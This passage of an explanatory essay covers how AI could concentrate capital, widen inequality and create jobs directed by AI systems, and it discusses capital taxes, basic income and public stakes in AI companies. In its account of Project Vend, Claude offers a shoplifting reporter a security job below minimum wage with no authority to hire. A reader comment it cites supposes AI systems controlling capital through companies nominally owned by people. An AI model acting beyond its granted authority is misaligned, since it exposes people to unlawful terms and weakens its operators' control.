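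Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment, which suggests that a company can stay competitive for a while without much help from the fourth link. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *The News International*. The two companies may be at different stages or measuring different things.

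Faster research creates a lasting lead only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If research doubles in speed at both companies, the rival reaches the leader's current position in three months instead of six. If only the leader's research doubles in speed, after a year the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one. The gap has grown from six months of progress to 18. METR's assessment of one company can't show whether its rivals are speeding up too.

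### What would show that a lead is permanent

A large market share wouldn't be enough for AI companies to keep the profits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites Carl Shapiro's point that market concentration can rise without competition weakening, because efficient firms win customers.

Persistent high profits would be better evidence. Anthropic's lead would look durable if its adjusted margin rose to 50% and stayed there for five years, even after it paid to train each new model and rivals with similar amounts of compute tried to undercut it. A year of high margins during a chip shortage would be much weaker evidence.

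For the leading AI companies to keep the profits, their followers would also have to fall further behind. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, the leading developers have to keep releasing new models to hold their lead. If the lag grows every year even for rivals that spend as much as the leader, the leader probably has something they can't copy or buy.

It would also help to know whether customers stay when a rival offers a better model for less. According to the retention figure Rijo quotes, existing customers spent about nine times as much with Anthropic as they had a year earlier. But that was during a boom in which the company's revenue grew twelvefold, so the figure is weak evidence of whether customers would leave for a better offer.

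Prices and market shares might not reveal a developer's lead if it kept its best models for itself and used them to do research or enter other industries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's internal models make the acceleration clear, whereas its public models alone would fit a single sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. Regulators would need access to results from internal models to spot a growing lead early.

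## Who would own the capital

No matter how chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers divide the profits of AI, the money belongs to the companies' owners. A high capital share therefore produces inequality among people only if some own much more capital than others.

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient. For income, it is the average gap between two people's incomes, across every possible pair, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has all of it. If a tenth of a country's people shared all the income equally and everyone else had none, the Gini would be 0.9.

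Suppose wages are only 6% of income and every resident owns an equal share of the capital. The income Gini then can't exceed 0.06, however unequal wages are, because people split the other 94% equally. If the Gini for capital were 0.9 instead, the income Gini would be about 0.85 even if everyone earned the same wage.

### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Shares in public companies are even more concentrated, with a Gini that appears to be well over 0.9. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of these shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

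If capital received all income and every kind of capital were equally productive, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75, the same as the wealth Gini. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because poorer households own less productive kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. Most of its value isn't in the land either, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

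A home protects its owner from rising rents, which could matter a lot if AI companies compete with households for land. But it wouldn't give the owner a share of the profits from automation.

### How the gap could widen

Trammell and Patel think the income Gini would settle at a very high level after full automation, even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. They use 0.95 as an illustration, though they didn't derive it from a model. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

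Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved more than other people or earned higher returns, and historically they have done both. Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital that earns 10% a year, and have no other income. One reinvests 80% of its return and the other reinvests 20%. In the first year, the frugal family spends $20,000 and the other spends $80,000. After fifty years, the frugal family has $46.9 million and the other has $2.7 million. The frugal family starts to spend more than the other after about 24 years, and by year fifty it spends over four times as much.

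The gap depends heavily on the return:

| Annual return | Frugal family after 50 years | Other family after 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.1 million | $1.6 million | 4 |
| 10% | $46.9 million | $2.7 million | 17 |
| 20% | $1.67 billion | $7.1 million | 235 |

Wages hold this process back. Suppose that, in the 5% case, each family also earned a wage that started at $100,000 and grew 2% a year, and spent all of it. After fifty years, the frugal family's total income would be 1.8 times the other's, instead of more than four times.

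Large investors can hire better managers and buy into companies that small investors can't. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. If the frugal family in the 10% example earned 12%, it would end up with about $98 million, more than twice what it would have at 10%.

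Part of this advantage comes from privately held companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New companies often grow fastest while still private, so founders, early employees and private investors get most of the gains. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explained its technology to the public might lose its advantage over competitors. Anthropic's planned stock market listing will let small investors buy in, but only after private investors have received the gains from its early growth. But AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

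At present, new founders keep overtaking families with old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own. Families could still lose their fortunes by overspending, but trusts can prevent that, and heirs who did spend everything couldn't earn it back by working. Most young people now build wealth by saving from their wages, and without wages they would depend on what their parents gave them.

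The same applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers with little equipment and could import machines and know-how. If robots can do the work anywhere, having many workers is no longer an advantage. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $20,000. If both earn the same return, save the same fraction of it and have stable populations, the first will stay ten times as rich. Oil has already attracted American data centres to the Gulf states, so countries with the right natural resources might do better. But owners of natural resources receive only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

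A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, will probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change would keep creating new kinds of assets that AI systems would understand better than human investors. AI systems can't legally own property today, so this would require either a change in the law or companies that people own on paper but AI systems control in practice.

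### Fewer ways to rise without capital

People who start with little money sometimes become rich or powerful through talent. The forum essay that describes AI as an increasingly general substitute for labour argues that AI would close off most of the ways they do this, because money could buy talent directly.

Talent is currently hard to buy. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has dominated it. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about the highest salary. An AI system that did research would have none of these drawbacks, since anyone with enough chips could run as many copies as they liked. A venture capital fund could pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI without looking for human founders, and keep the shares that founders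 get today.

The essay predicts that careers in science will close in the same way. Politics might be less affected, because most people probably want human politicians and because politicians make the rules.

This argument holds only if AI can do everything a founder does, including deciding which company to start. Until then, AI may make it easier to succeed with little capital, since a small team can do more without hiring. Even afterwards, people with modest savings could get lucky. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone who wants to catch up should take unusually large risks, though they warn that most who try this will go bust.

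### How access to finance divides people

In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2024) show how a population could split into capitalists and workers even if everyone were equally good at working. In their model, one group is better at investing than the other. They cite estimates that put the gap in returns between such groups at 1 to 3 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk.

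A small difference in investment skill is enough to split people into a group that lives on capital and a group that lives on wages. Suppose good investors are willing to save as long as machines earn 8%, while the others lose two percentage points to bad investments and will save only if machines earn 10%. The good investors keep buying machines until the return falls to 8%, and at that point nobody else has a reason to save.

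How these groups fare depends on a race between automation and investment, as in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Each year, machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that still need people. The tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. If the number of workers stays the same and both capital and output grow at a rate g, pay grows at

$$g_W = \frac{g-\theta}{\sigma}$$

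Capital's share of income approaches 100% if pay grows more slowly than capital. This happens when θ, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, is greater than (1 − σ)g, where g is capital's annual growth rate. With σ = 0.5 and capital growing 4% a year, the threshold is 2%. If machines took over 3% of the remaining tasks each year, pay would still grow by 2% a year, but capital income would grow by 4%.

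Bond and Kremens also let people choose how much to save and work, which gives the condition

$$\theta > (1-\sigma)(A_K-\delta-\rho)$$

Here A<sub>K</sub> is what a unit of capital would produce each year if machines did everything, δ is the rate at which the owners' capital depreciates and ρ is the owners' impatience. Faster depreciation makes it easier for all income to go to capital in this model, but harder in Albrecht's. The results differ because Bond and Kremens assume machines and people are hard to substitute for each other, so a shortage of machines hurts workers.

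They estimate that automation has been too slow to meet the condition. With σ = 0.5, data for 1970 to 2019 imply that machines took over about 0.9% of the remaining human tasks each year. The threshold is at least 2.4%, so automation would have to become nearly three times as fast. That isn't a large margin if AI can eventually do most work, and the data predate modern AI.

If automation is fast enough, workers start investing too, but they earn a lower return than owners. With the parameter values Bond and Kremens prefer, a gap of two percentage points in returns would make workers' spending grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than owners'. After fifty years, workers' spending would have fallen by almost 40% relative to owners'.

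### Taxing capital

These forecasts all assume that governments don't redistribute enough to prevent the predicted outcomes. Trammell and Patel argue that a highly progressive global tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Trammell and Patel think full automation would make such a tax easier to justify. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But the tax would be harder to collect. Investors can move their capital to a country with lower taxes by building all their new machines there. If an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and returns are 5%, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much as the other. If returns are 100%,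 it takes less than a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the countries trying to put pressure on it, which is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global.

A capital tax would also slow growth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest 80% of what they receive, so the economy grows by 16% a year. If the government takes a quarter of the return and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to 12%. After twenty years, the economy would be about half the size it would have been without the tax.

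Albrecht instead objects that the tax would hurt workers for as long as their labour still matters. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, the tax makes them invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return. Workers then have less equipment, so their pay falls.

In his transition scenario, with σ = 2 and machines that have to earn 14% to be worth buying, capital quadruples and pay rises 40%. If the government took half of what capital earns after depreciation, savers would still want 4% after tax, so machines would have to earn 18%, with 10% covering depreciation, 4% going to the government and 4% to the saver. Capital would stop growing at 1.44 times today's level, and pay would rise only 8%. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, their income would be 27% higher than today instead of 40%.

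Global coordination wouldn't solve this problem, because people in any country could avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it. But the problem would take time to appear. In the first year, before investment had responded, giving the revenue to workers would raise their income by about 17%.

The two positions mostly apply to different periods. In the scenario where labour's share approaches zero, capital always earns at least 6% after depreciation. A government could take just under a third of that and still leave savers with more than 4%, so capital would keep growing. The effect on wages would matter little because hardly anyone would live on them. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024), which supports this timing, workers prefer higher capital taxes in the long run but lower ones during the transition. Compared with keeping taxes constant,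 the resulting policy benefits entrepreneurs even more than workers.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital. But it would leave ownership concentrated, and they worry about the political power that comes with it. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, but natural resources generate too little income for such a tax to replace most people's wages. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax would probably discourage saving less than a tax on the living.

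### Basic income or slower automation

A government could pay people a basic income out of taxes on capital, or it could slow automation down so that they keep earning wages. Bond and Kremens compare the two for a government that wants workers to receive a fraction X of national income. Long-run growth under each policy is

$$g_{\text{tax}} = \eta\left(A_K(1-X)-\delta-\rho\right)$$

$$g_{\text{slow}} = \eta\left(A_K(1-X)^{1/(1-\sigma)}-\delta-\rho\right)$$

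η measures how strongly growth responds to the return on capital. The exponent in the second formula is greater than 1, so slowing automation always costs more growth, unless tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Suppose A<sub>K</sub> is 20%, depreciation and impatience add up to 6%, σ and η are both 0.5 and the government wants workers to get 30% of income. Growth would be 7% a year with neither policy, 4% with the tax and 1.9% with slower automation. After fifty years, workers would receive almost three times as much under the tax.

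The model doesn't include politics. Workers can strike if the economy needs them, whereas people living on a basic income depend on future governments to keep paying it. The forum essay on AI and capital argues that states have educated their citizens and given them freedom partly because they needed skilled workers, and that AI would remove this incentive. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without it, because the ability to cause destruction is also a source of power, and many people might have it. Relying on this seems unwise, since a state with automated police and soldiers would have good reason to take that ability away.

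A basic income also requires enough new income to pay for it. Patel and his podcast guests discuss a "messy middle", in which AI displaces many workers without making the economy much richer. If AI does a $100,000 job for $95,000, the employer saves only $5,000, while the worker loses the whole salary. Trammell considers a messy middle possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow very fast. Imas worries more about workers being slowly pushed into worse-paid jobs, which might never cause an emergency that makes governments act.

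### Public ownership

Governments could also own some of the capital. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a fund that would give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies, according to his office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Newsday (2026) reports that the fund would get its shares through a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock. A one-time tax on existing shares discourages investment less than an annual tax, as long as investors believe that the government won't repeat it.

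According to Fortune (2026), the bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and a seven-member commission would represent the public's interest in them. Sanders expects a 5% dividend to pay every American about $1,000 a year. Because the public would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay the other shareholders the same amount, for a total of about $700 billion a year. Not all of them could afford that yet, since Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The payments would be far too small to replace wages, although they would grow if the companies' profits did.

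According to the forum essay, redistribution on this scale is unlikely to reach the top of the political agenda, since most large reductions in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or pandemics. Public opinion in 2026 gives some reason to think otherwise. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump spoke warmly of making the public a partner in the companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), and OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Public support may still not lead to a law, particularly one that takes half of some of the world's most valuable companies.

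In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the plan would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. The second problem could be serious, because a government that depended on dividends from AI companies might hesitate to regulate them or to let new competitors take their profits. A fund that owned shares in the whole economy would have less reason to protect any one company and would also cover the chip makers, landowners and other businesses that might end up with most of the gains.

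The British MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund, which *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) presents as a way to help build the machines and share the wealth. Poorer countries with few AI companies would have to buy shares abroad while their people still had wages to save from.

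## What counts as working for an AI system

Some people will probably still have jobs, whoever ends up owning the capital. The conjecture's third claim is that most of those jobs will be work for AI systems. How plausible this is depends on what counts as working for an AI system. Definitions could range from a loose one that covers anyone who follows a chatbot's advice to one that requires the AI system to be the legal employer, which would cover nobody.

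Four questions help to decide whether a particular job counts:

- Who chooses the steps?
- Who uses the result first?
- Who pays?
- Who benefits in the end?

A job counts as working for an AI system if the system chooses the steps or is the first to use the result. Pay and who ultimately benefits are relevant to the claims about income and ownership, but they don't affect whether the job counts.

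Suppose an AI system in a warehouse tells a worker which shelf to go to next. A customer receives the parcel, the warehouse company pays the wage and its shareholders take the profit. The worker still works for an AI system, because the system decides what the worker does next. If a human supervisor planned the same route, the roles of the customer, company and shareholders would stay the same, but the worker would no longer count as working for an AI system.

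People often follow software without working for it, so it helps to ask what happens when they ignore it. An accountant who rejects a chatbot's suggestion carries on as before, so the chatbot is a tool. But if a warehouse worker loses shifts for ignoring a system, the system is directing the work. An employer can turn a tool into a system that directs work, without changing the software, by penalising staff who depart from its suggestions.

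Working for a company that sells AI is different from working for an AI system. A salesperson at an AI developer takes instructions from a sales manager and deals with human customers. Revenue from AI pays the salesperson's salary, but no AI system directs or uses their work.

### Four test cases

| Work | Chooses the steps | Uses the result first | Pays | Benefits in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
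| Driving a taxi with satellite navigation | The driver | The passenger | The passenger | The driver and the passenger |
| Wiring a data centre | The electrician and a foreman | The company that runs the building | A building contractor | The building's owners and their customers |
| Filming chores to train robots | The worker, following a brief | A model in training | A staffing app or robotics company | The robotics company and its customers |
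| Restocking the shop Claude ran | Claude, for what to stock and when | The shop | Andon Labs | Anthropic, Andon Labs and the shop's customers |

A taxi driver can ignore the route that satellite navigation suggests, so the navigation system is a tool. A dispatch system would be more than a tool if it assigned every trip, set every route and stopped offering work to drivers who took another road.

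The electrician who wires a data centre is harder to classify. AI systems will eventually use the electricity, but the company that runs the building uses the wiring first, and it could rent the same space to a bank. If indirect contributions counted, so would the work of the miner who dug the copper and the cook who fed the miner. The category would then cover much of the economy, and the third claim would be true but uninteresting. So wiring a data centre counts only if an AI system plans the electrician's work. Such jobs are still worth tracking separately, as work that exists because of demand for AI.

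Filming chores for a robotics company does count as working for an AI system, though the case is less clear. The company's engineers handle the footage, but it is made for a model to learn from rather than for people to watch.

The clearest case of people working for an AI system is Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could also send messages asking for physical help, and Andon Labs employees periodically restocked the shop.

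The people at Andon Labs were following Claude's choices, but Claude had little power over them. Andon Labs had helped set up the experiment and, unknown to Claude, also played the wholesaler. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, explains that Claude could not pay for goods itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. When a staff member reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claude had no authority to hire anyone.

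### Supplying a body

AI systems often need people for physical tasks they can't do themselves. DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, drives itself but can't load its own cargo. The company offers drivers about $5 to collect an order from a restaurant and put it in the robot, according to *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* (Gil, 2026). One driver in Mesa, Arizona, drove about two miles to do this and had to photograph each step.

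The job took about five minutes, so the pay comes to $60 an hour if another job follows immediately. If the driver spends 15 more minutes waiting and travelling, the pay drops to $15 an hour before car expenses. The robot is the first to use the result, so this counts as work for an AI system even if a person at DoorDash designed every step.

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, tries to extend this kind of hiring to anything AI agents can't do themselves. An agent or a person posts a task, chooses an applicant and checks proof that the work is done. The site holds the payment in escrow until the requester approves the work. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles that list over 100 countries, but having a profile doesn't mean that someone has found work. Most of the requesters also seem to be people rather than AI agents.

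*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. The requester was labeled as human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. The labels come from users or the platform, and outsiders can't verify them. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

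An earlier sample suggests that the labels miss some automated posting. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February and found that 99, about a third, had come through channels built for software instead of the ordinary website. All 99 had the label "human". A person can use those channels too, and an agent can operate a web browser and look like a person, so the share of listings that an AI system decided to post could be below the 9% that YeckehZaare's labels imply or above a third.

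Two completed jobs show that the label might reveal little about who the work is for. In October 2026, someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". By the definition used here, the sign was probably wrong, because a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, came up with the idea and made the offer to try out the platform. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, so it's hard to say who or what wanted the video.

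Most of the work pays little. In the February sample, the median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10. About 31% of the listings YeckehZaare examined also required proof of identity, and 37% required a photo. The advertised price doesn't reflect this loss of privacy.

Only about half of the tasks involved doing something in the physical world. The share was 75% for listings labeled agent or bot and 45% for those labeled human, as one would expect if the main thing agents lack is a body. But the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, so one or two active users could account for much of the difference. YeckehZaare treats this pattern as a hypothesis.

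The market is also tiny compared with the number of people who signed up. There are about a thousand profiles for every listing in the May sample, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Two rival sites were nearly empty. If each of the 72 agent or bot listings had hired one person at $25, the total would have been $1,800. Some listings hire many people, so the total could be several times higher, but it would still be very small.

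### Regular jobs under an AI manager

Andon Labs has gone further than one-off tasks. It opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna in effect acts as chief executive and chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. For a café the company also runs, an AI agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers.

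In August, one of Luna's workers lost their job. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. In the fuller account in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines described this as an AI firing a person, and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) also attributes the decision to Luna.

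Those people were doing another kind of work for an AI system, holding legal responsibility for its decisions. Somebody has to sign the lease, run the payroll and answer any claim for unfair dismissal. This might take only a few hours a month, and one company could do it for hundreds of shops, so it is unlikely to employ many people. It could still be well paid, because the person who signs bears the risk.

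The shop's staff are much better off than someone on RentAHuman because they have regular hours, guaranteed wages and an employer they can name. However, Andon Labs runs these businesses partly to find out what AI agents can do, so it has reasons to treat staff well that an ordinary low-margin shop might not. Two jobs in an experiment are weak evidence of what AI-managed work would normally be like.

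### Supplying training data and demonstrations

People also produce material that AI systems learn from. For a chatbot, this can mean writing a good answer to a question, choosing the better of two answers or explaining why one is wrong. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale recruit people for this work and sell the results to AI developers.

Robots need data that teaches them how to move their hands, and the internet has much less of this than text. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that a staffing app best known for supplying line cooks now pays people to wear a camera and record themselves. RentAHuman offers data collection as well as errands.

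This work also includes skilled trades. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a lab that gives away home repairs, including electrical work, so that wearable sensors can record how people do them. The householder gets a working boiler, and the recording goes to a model. If the repair would normally cost $200, the lab is in effect paying $200 for the recording and presumably expects the data to be worth at least that much.

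One recorded demonstration can train any number of robots, whereas someone has to load a delivery robot every time it goes out. Suppose someone earns $20 for an hour of footage and 10,000 robots learn from it. The footage costs a fifth of a cent per robot, and the company doesn't have to buy it again. Demand for demonstrations therefore depends on how many new skills developers want to teach, and it could fall even if the number of robots rises sharply.

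The work can also undermine the jobs it records. If enough plumbers wear sensors and the training succeeds, robots will eventually compete with plumbers. The less compute the robots need, the lower the ceiling on a plumber's pay. Refusing to wear the sensors gives a plumber little protection, because the lab needs recordings from only a small fraction of the trade.

### Checking output

Robotaxi companies employ people to help cars that can't work out what to do. When a remote assistant tells a car which lane is clear, the car is the first to use the answer, so the assistant is working for an AI system. Guillaud (2026) recalls in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* that Cruise, an early operator that has since closed its robotaxi service, had 1.5 workers for every car, who stepped in every two to five kilometres. At that rate, Cruise can't have saved much labour by replacing drivers.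 Those figures are several years old and are probably a poor guide to robotaxis today, but they show that a machine can look autonomous to its passengers and still need a lot of human work.

Much other checking doesn't count as working for an AI system. An editor who corrects a chatbot's draft before publishing it is using a tool, because the editor decides what the article should be and readers use the result. The same is true of most of the engineers at Google DeepMind who still steer AI-written code. If the editor's corrections also went back to the developer to train the next model, the same work would serve both the readers and an AI system.

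### Building and maintaining hardware

In August 2026, Landymore reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft had found jobs cleaning and servicing robotaxis for Waymo, a sister company of Google. This is close to what the gravity-well conjecture predicts, since people who used to drive passengers now look after the machines that may replace them.

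Only part of a Waymo depot worker's job is work for an AI system. Reist (2026) interviewed one such worker for *Cleaning Up Poop*. Retrieving a stranded car is work for the system that drives it, which can't continue without help, but cleaning a seat is work for the next passenger. A depot worker may do both in one shift.

The number of such jobs could grow even as total employment fell sharply. Suppose one depot worker can look after ten self-driving cars, each of which used to need a driver. If 1,000 taxis become self-driving, 1,000 driving jobs disappear and 100 depot jobs replace them. Most of the human work left in that fleet would then be maintenance, as the third claim predicts, but the fleet would have 900 fewer jobs.

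Electricians, plumbers and many other tradespeople build data centres, but AI systems rarely direct them at present, so most of that work falls outside the definition. The work also declines once a building is finished, because data centres need few people to run them.

### How much of this work exists, and who the employer is

Work that an AI system directs on its own initiative seems to be the rarest kind. The known cases are 72 listings whose labels can't be verified and a few jobs in Andon Labs' shops and cafés. More people probably load, clean and assist robots, since every company with a robot fleet needs this work. Even more people probably work on training data, because several companies do little else, but a few individual jobs don't show how many people depend on it for a living.

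All of this work together is probably a very small part of employment. Even if everyone with a RentAHuman profile worked full time for AI systems, they would be less than 0.02% of the 5 billion workers in Restrepo's calculation. The third claim is therefore a forecast of a much larger change, and current numbers do little to support it.

The most useful test for identifying the employer is who controls the money, who can overrule the AI system and who would be legally responsible. By that test, the employer is Andon Labs in the shop; DoorDash, Waymo or a contractor for the robots; and the developer or the company that recruits for it for training data. None of these workers depends on an AI system that spends its own money.

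On RentAHuman, the employer in this sense is whoever is behind the account, and the worker may be unable to find out who that is. If an agent rejects a worker's video and withholds the $25, the worker may not know whether a person has watched it.

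## Why people might take instructions from AI systems at work

Very few people work for AI systems today. That would change only if employers found it more profitable to have AI systems manage people than to keep human managers or replace the workers altogether. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how firms would make this choice for office work.

### How many people one expert can help

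Firms in the model employ workers, who attempt problems, and solvers, who help when a worker gets stuck. In a law firm, the workers would be associates and the solvers would be partners. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of problems they can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output. A worker spends one unit of time on each problem, and each request for help takes h units of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

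Workers need help with a fraction 1 − z of their problems, so n workers take up hn(1 − z) of a solver's time. The solver is fully busy when that equals 1, which gives the number of workers one solver can help:

$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

If helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one, one solver can help four workers who each solve half their problems, or ten who each solve 80%. If better communication halved the helping time, the solver could help eight workers who solve half.

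Suppose the solver can handle 90% of problems and each of four workers can handle half. With the solver's help, the workers would solve 90% of their four problems, or 3.6. If all five people worked separately, they would solve only 2.9. The firm gains because the solver doesn't spend time on routine problems.

Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent compute and turn each unit into an AI agent with knowledge z<sub>AI</sub>. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, or it can work alone. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more compute than people could work with, so some agents always work alone. An agent working alone produces z<sub>AI</sub> on average, and competition between firms sets the rent on a unit of compute at z<sub>AI</sub> too.

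A person who works under an AI solver then earns

$$w(z) = z_{AI}\left(1-\frac{1}{n(z)}\right)$$

and a person who solves problems for AI workers earns

$$w(z) = n(z_{AI})\,(z-z_{AI})$$

Suppose an AI can solve 85% of problems and people can solve only 20%. With h = 0.5, one AI solver can help 2.5 people, and together they produce 2.125. The compute costs 0.85, which leaves 0.51 for each person. Each would earn 0.2 working alone, so they more than double their pay by following the AI's advice on the 80% of problems they can't solve themselves.

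### Who gains from basic and advanced AI

Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as people who were solvers. Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which raises demand for solvers, so the most knowledgeable human workers move up into solving. Advanced AI makes expertise cheap, so the least knowledgeable human solvers go back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers start taking their problems to AI.

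The table shows the model's results under settings that Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations. Helping takes half as long as attempting a problem, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Problems the person can solve alone | Pay before AI | Pay with basic AI (solves 42.5%) | Pay with advanced AI (solves 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
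| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With basic AI, roughly the top 40% of people gain and everyone else loses. Human workers face competition from cheap AI workers and get worse help, because the best solvers have switched to helping the AI workers. Ide and Talamàs cite research in investment banks, which found that junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the juniors.

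With advanced AI, roughly the bottom 63% and the top 5% of people gain. The people in between lose, including experts who know about as much as the AI does. About a third of all people then take their unsolved problems to an AI.

People work for AI systems in both cases, but at different ends of the pay scale. With basic AI, nobody in this example takes advice from an AI, but the most knowledgeable 30% of people solve problems for AI workers. They count as working for an AI system because the AI is the first to use their answers, and they earn more than anyone else. One AI model could have both effects in different places. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI might count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people need less knowledge to become solvers.

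Workers do better still if the AI can only give advice. Some compute then sits idle, so its price falls to zero and people who rely on the AI keep everything they produce. With the advanced AI in the table, someone who can't solve any problems alone would earn 0.85 instead of 0.43. Nearly all of the most knowledgeable people would earn less than with autonomous AI. A government that banned autonomous AI would therefore reduce inequality in pay, but it would also reduce total output.

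The model seriously simplifies by ranking people and AI on a single ladder. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs allow two kinds of knowledge, and a problem may require both. Suppose a person can handle 90% of the legal difficulties in a set of cases but only 30% of the technical ones, while for an AI the figures are reversed. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, each can solve 27% of the cases alone, and together they could solve 81%. Neither is simply the other's adviser, and the person remains useful even though the AI knows far more about the technical side.

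### When people become redundant

Nobody in the table loses their job, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI agents can do. Under that assumption, it is better to give an AI agent a new problem than one a person is already working on.

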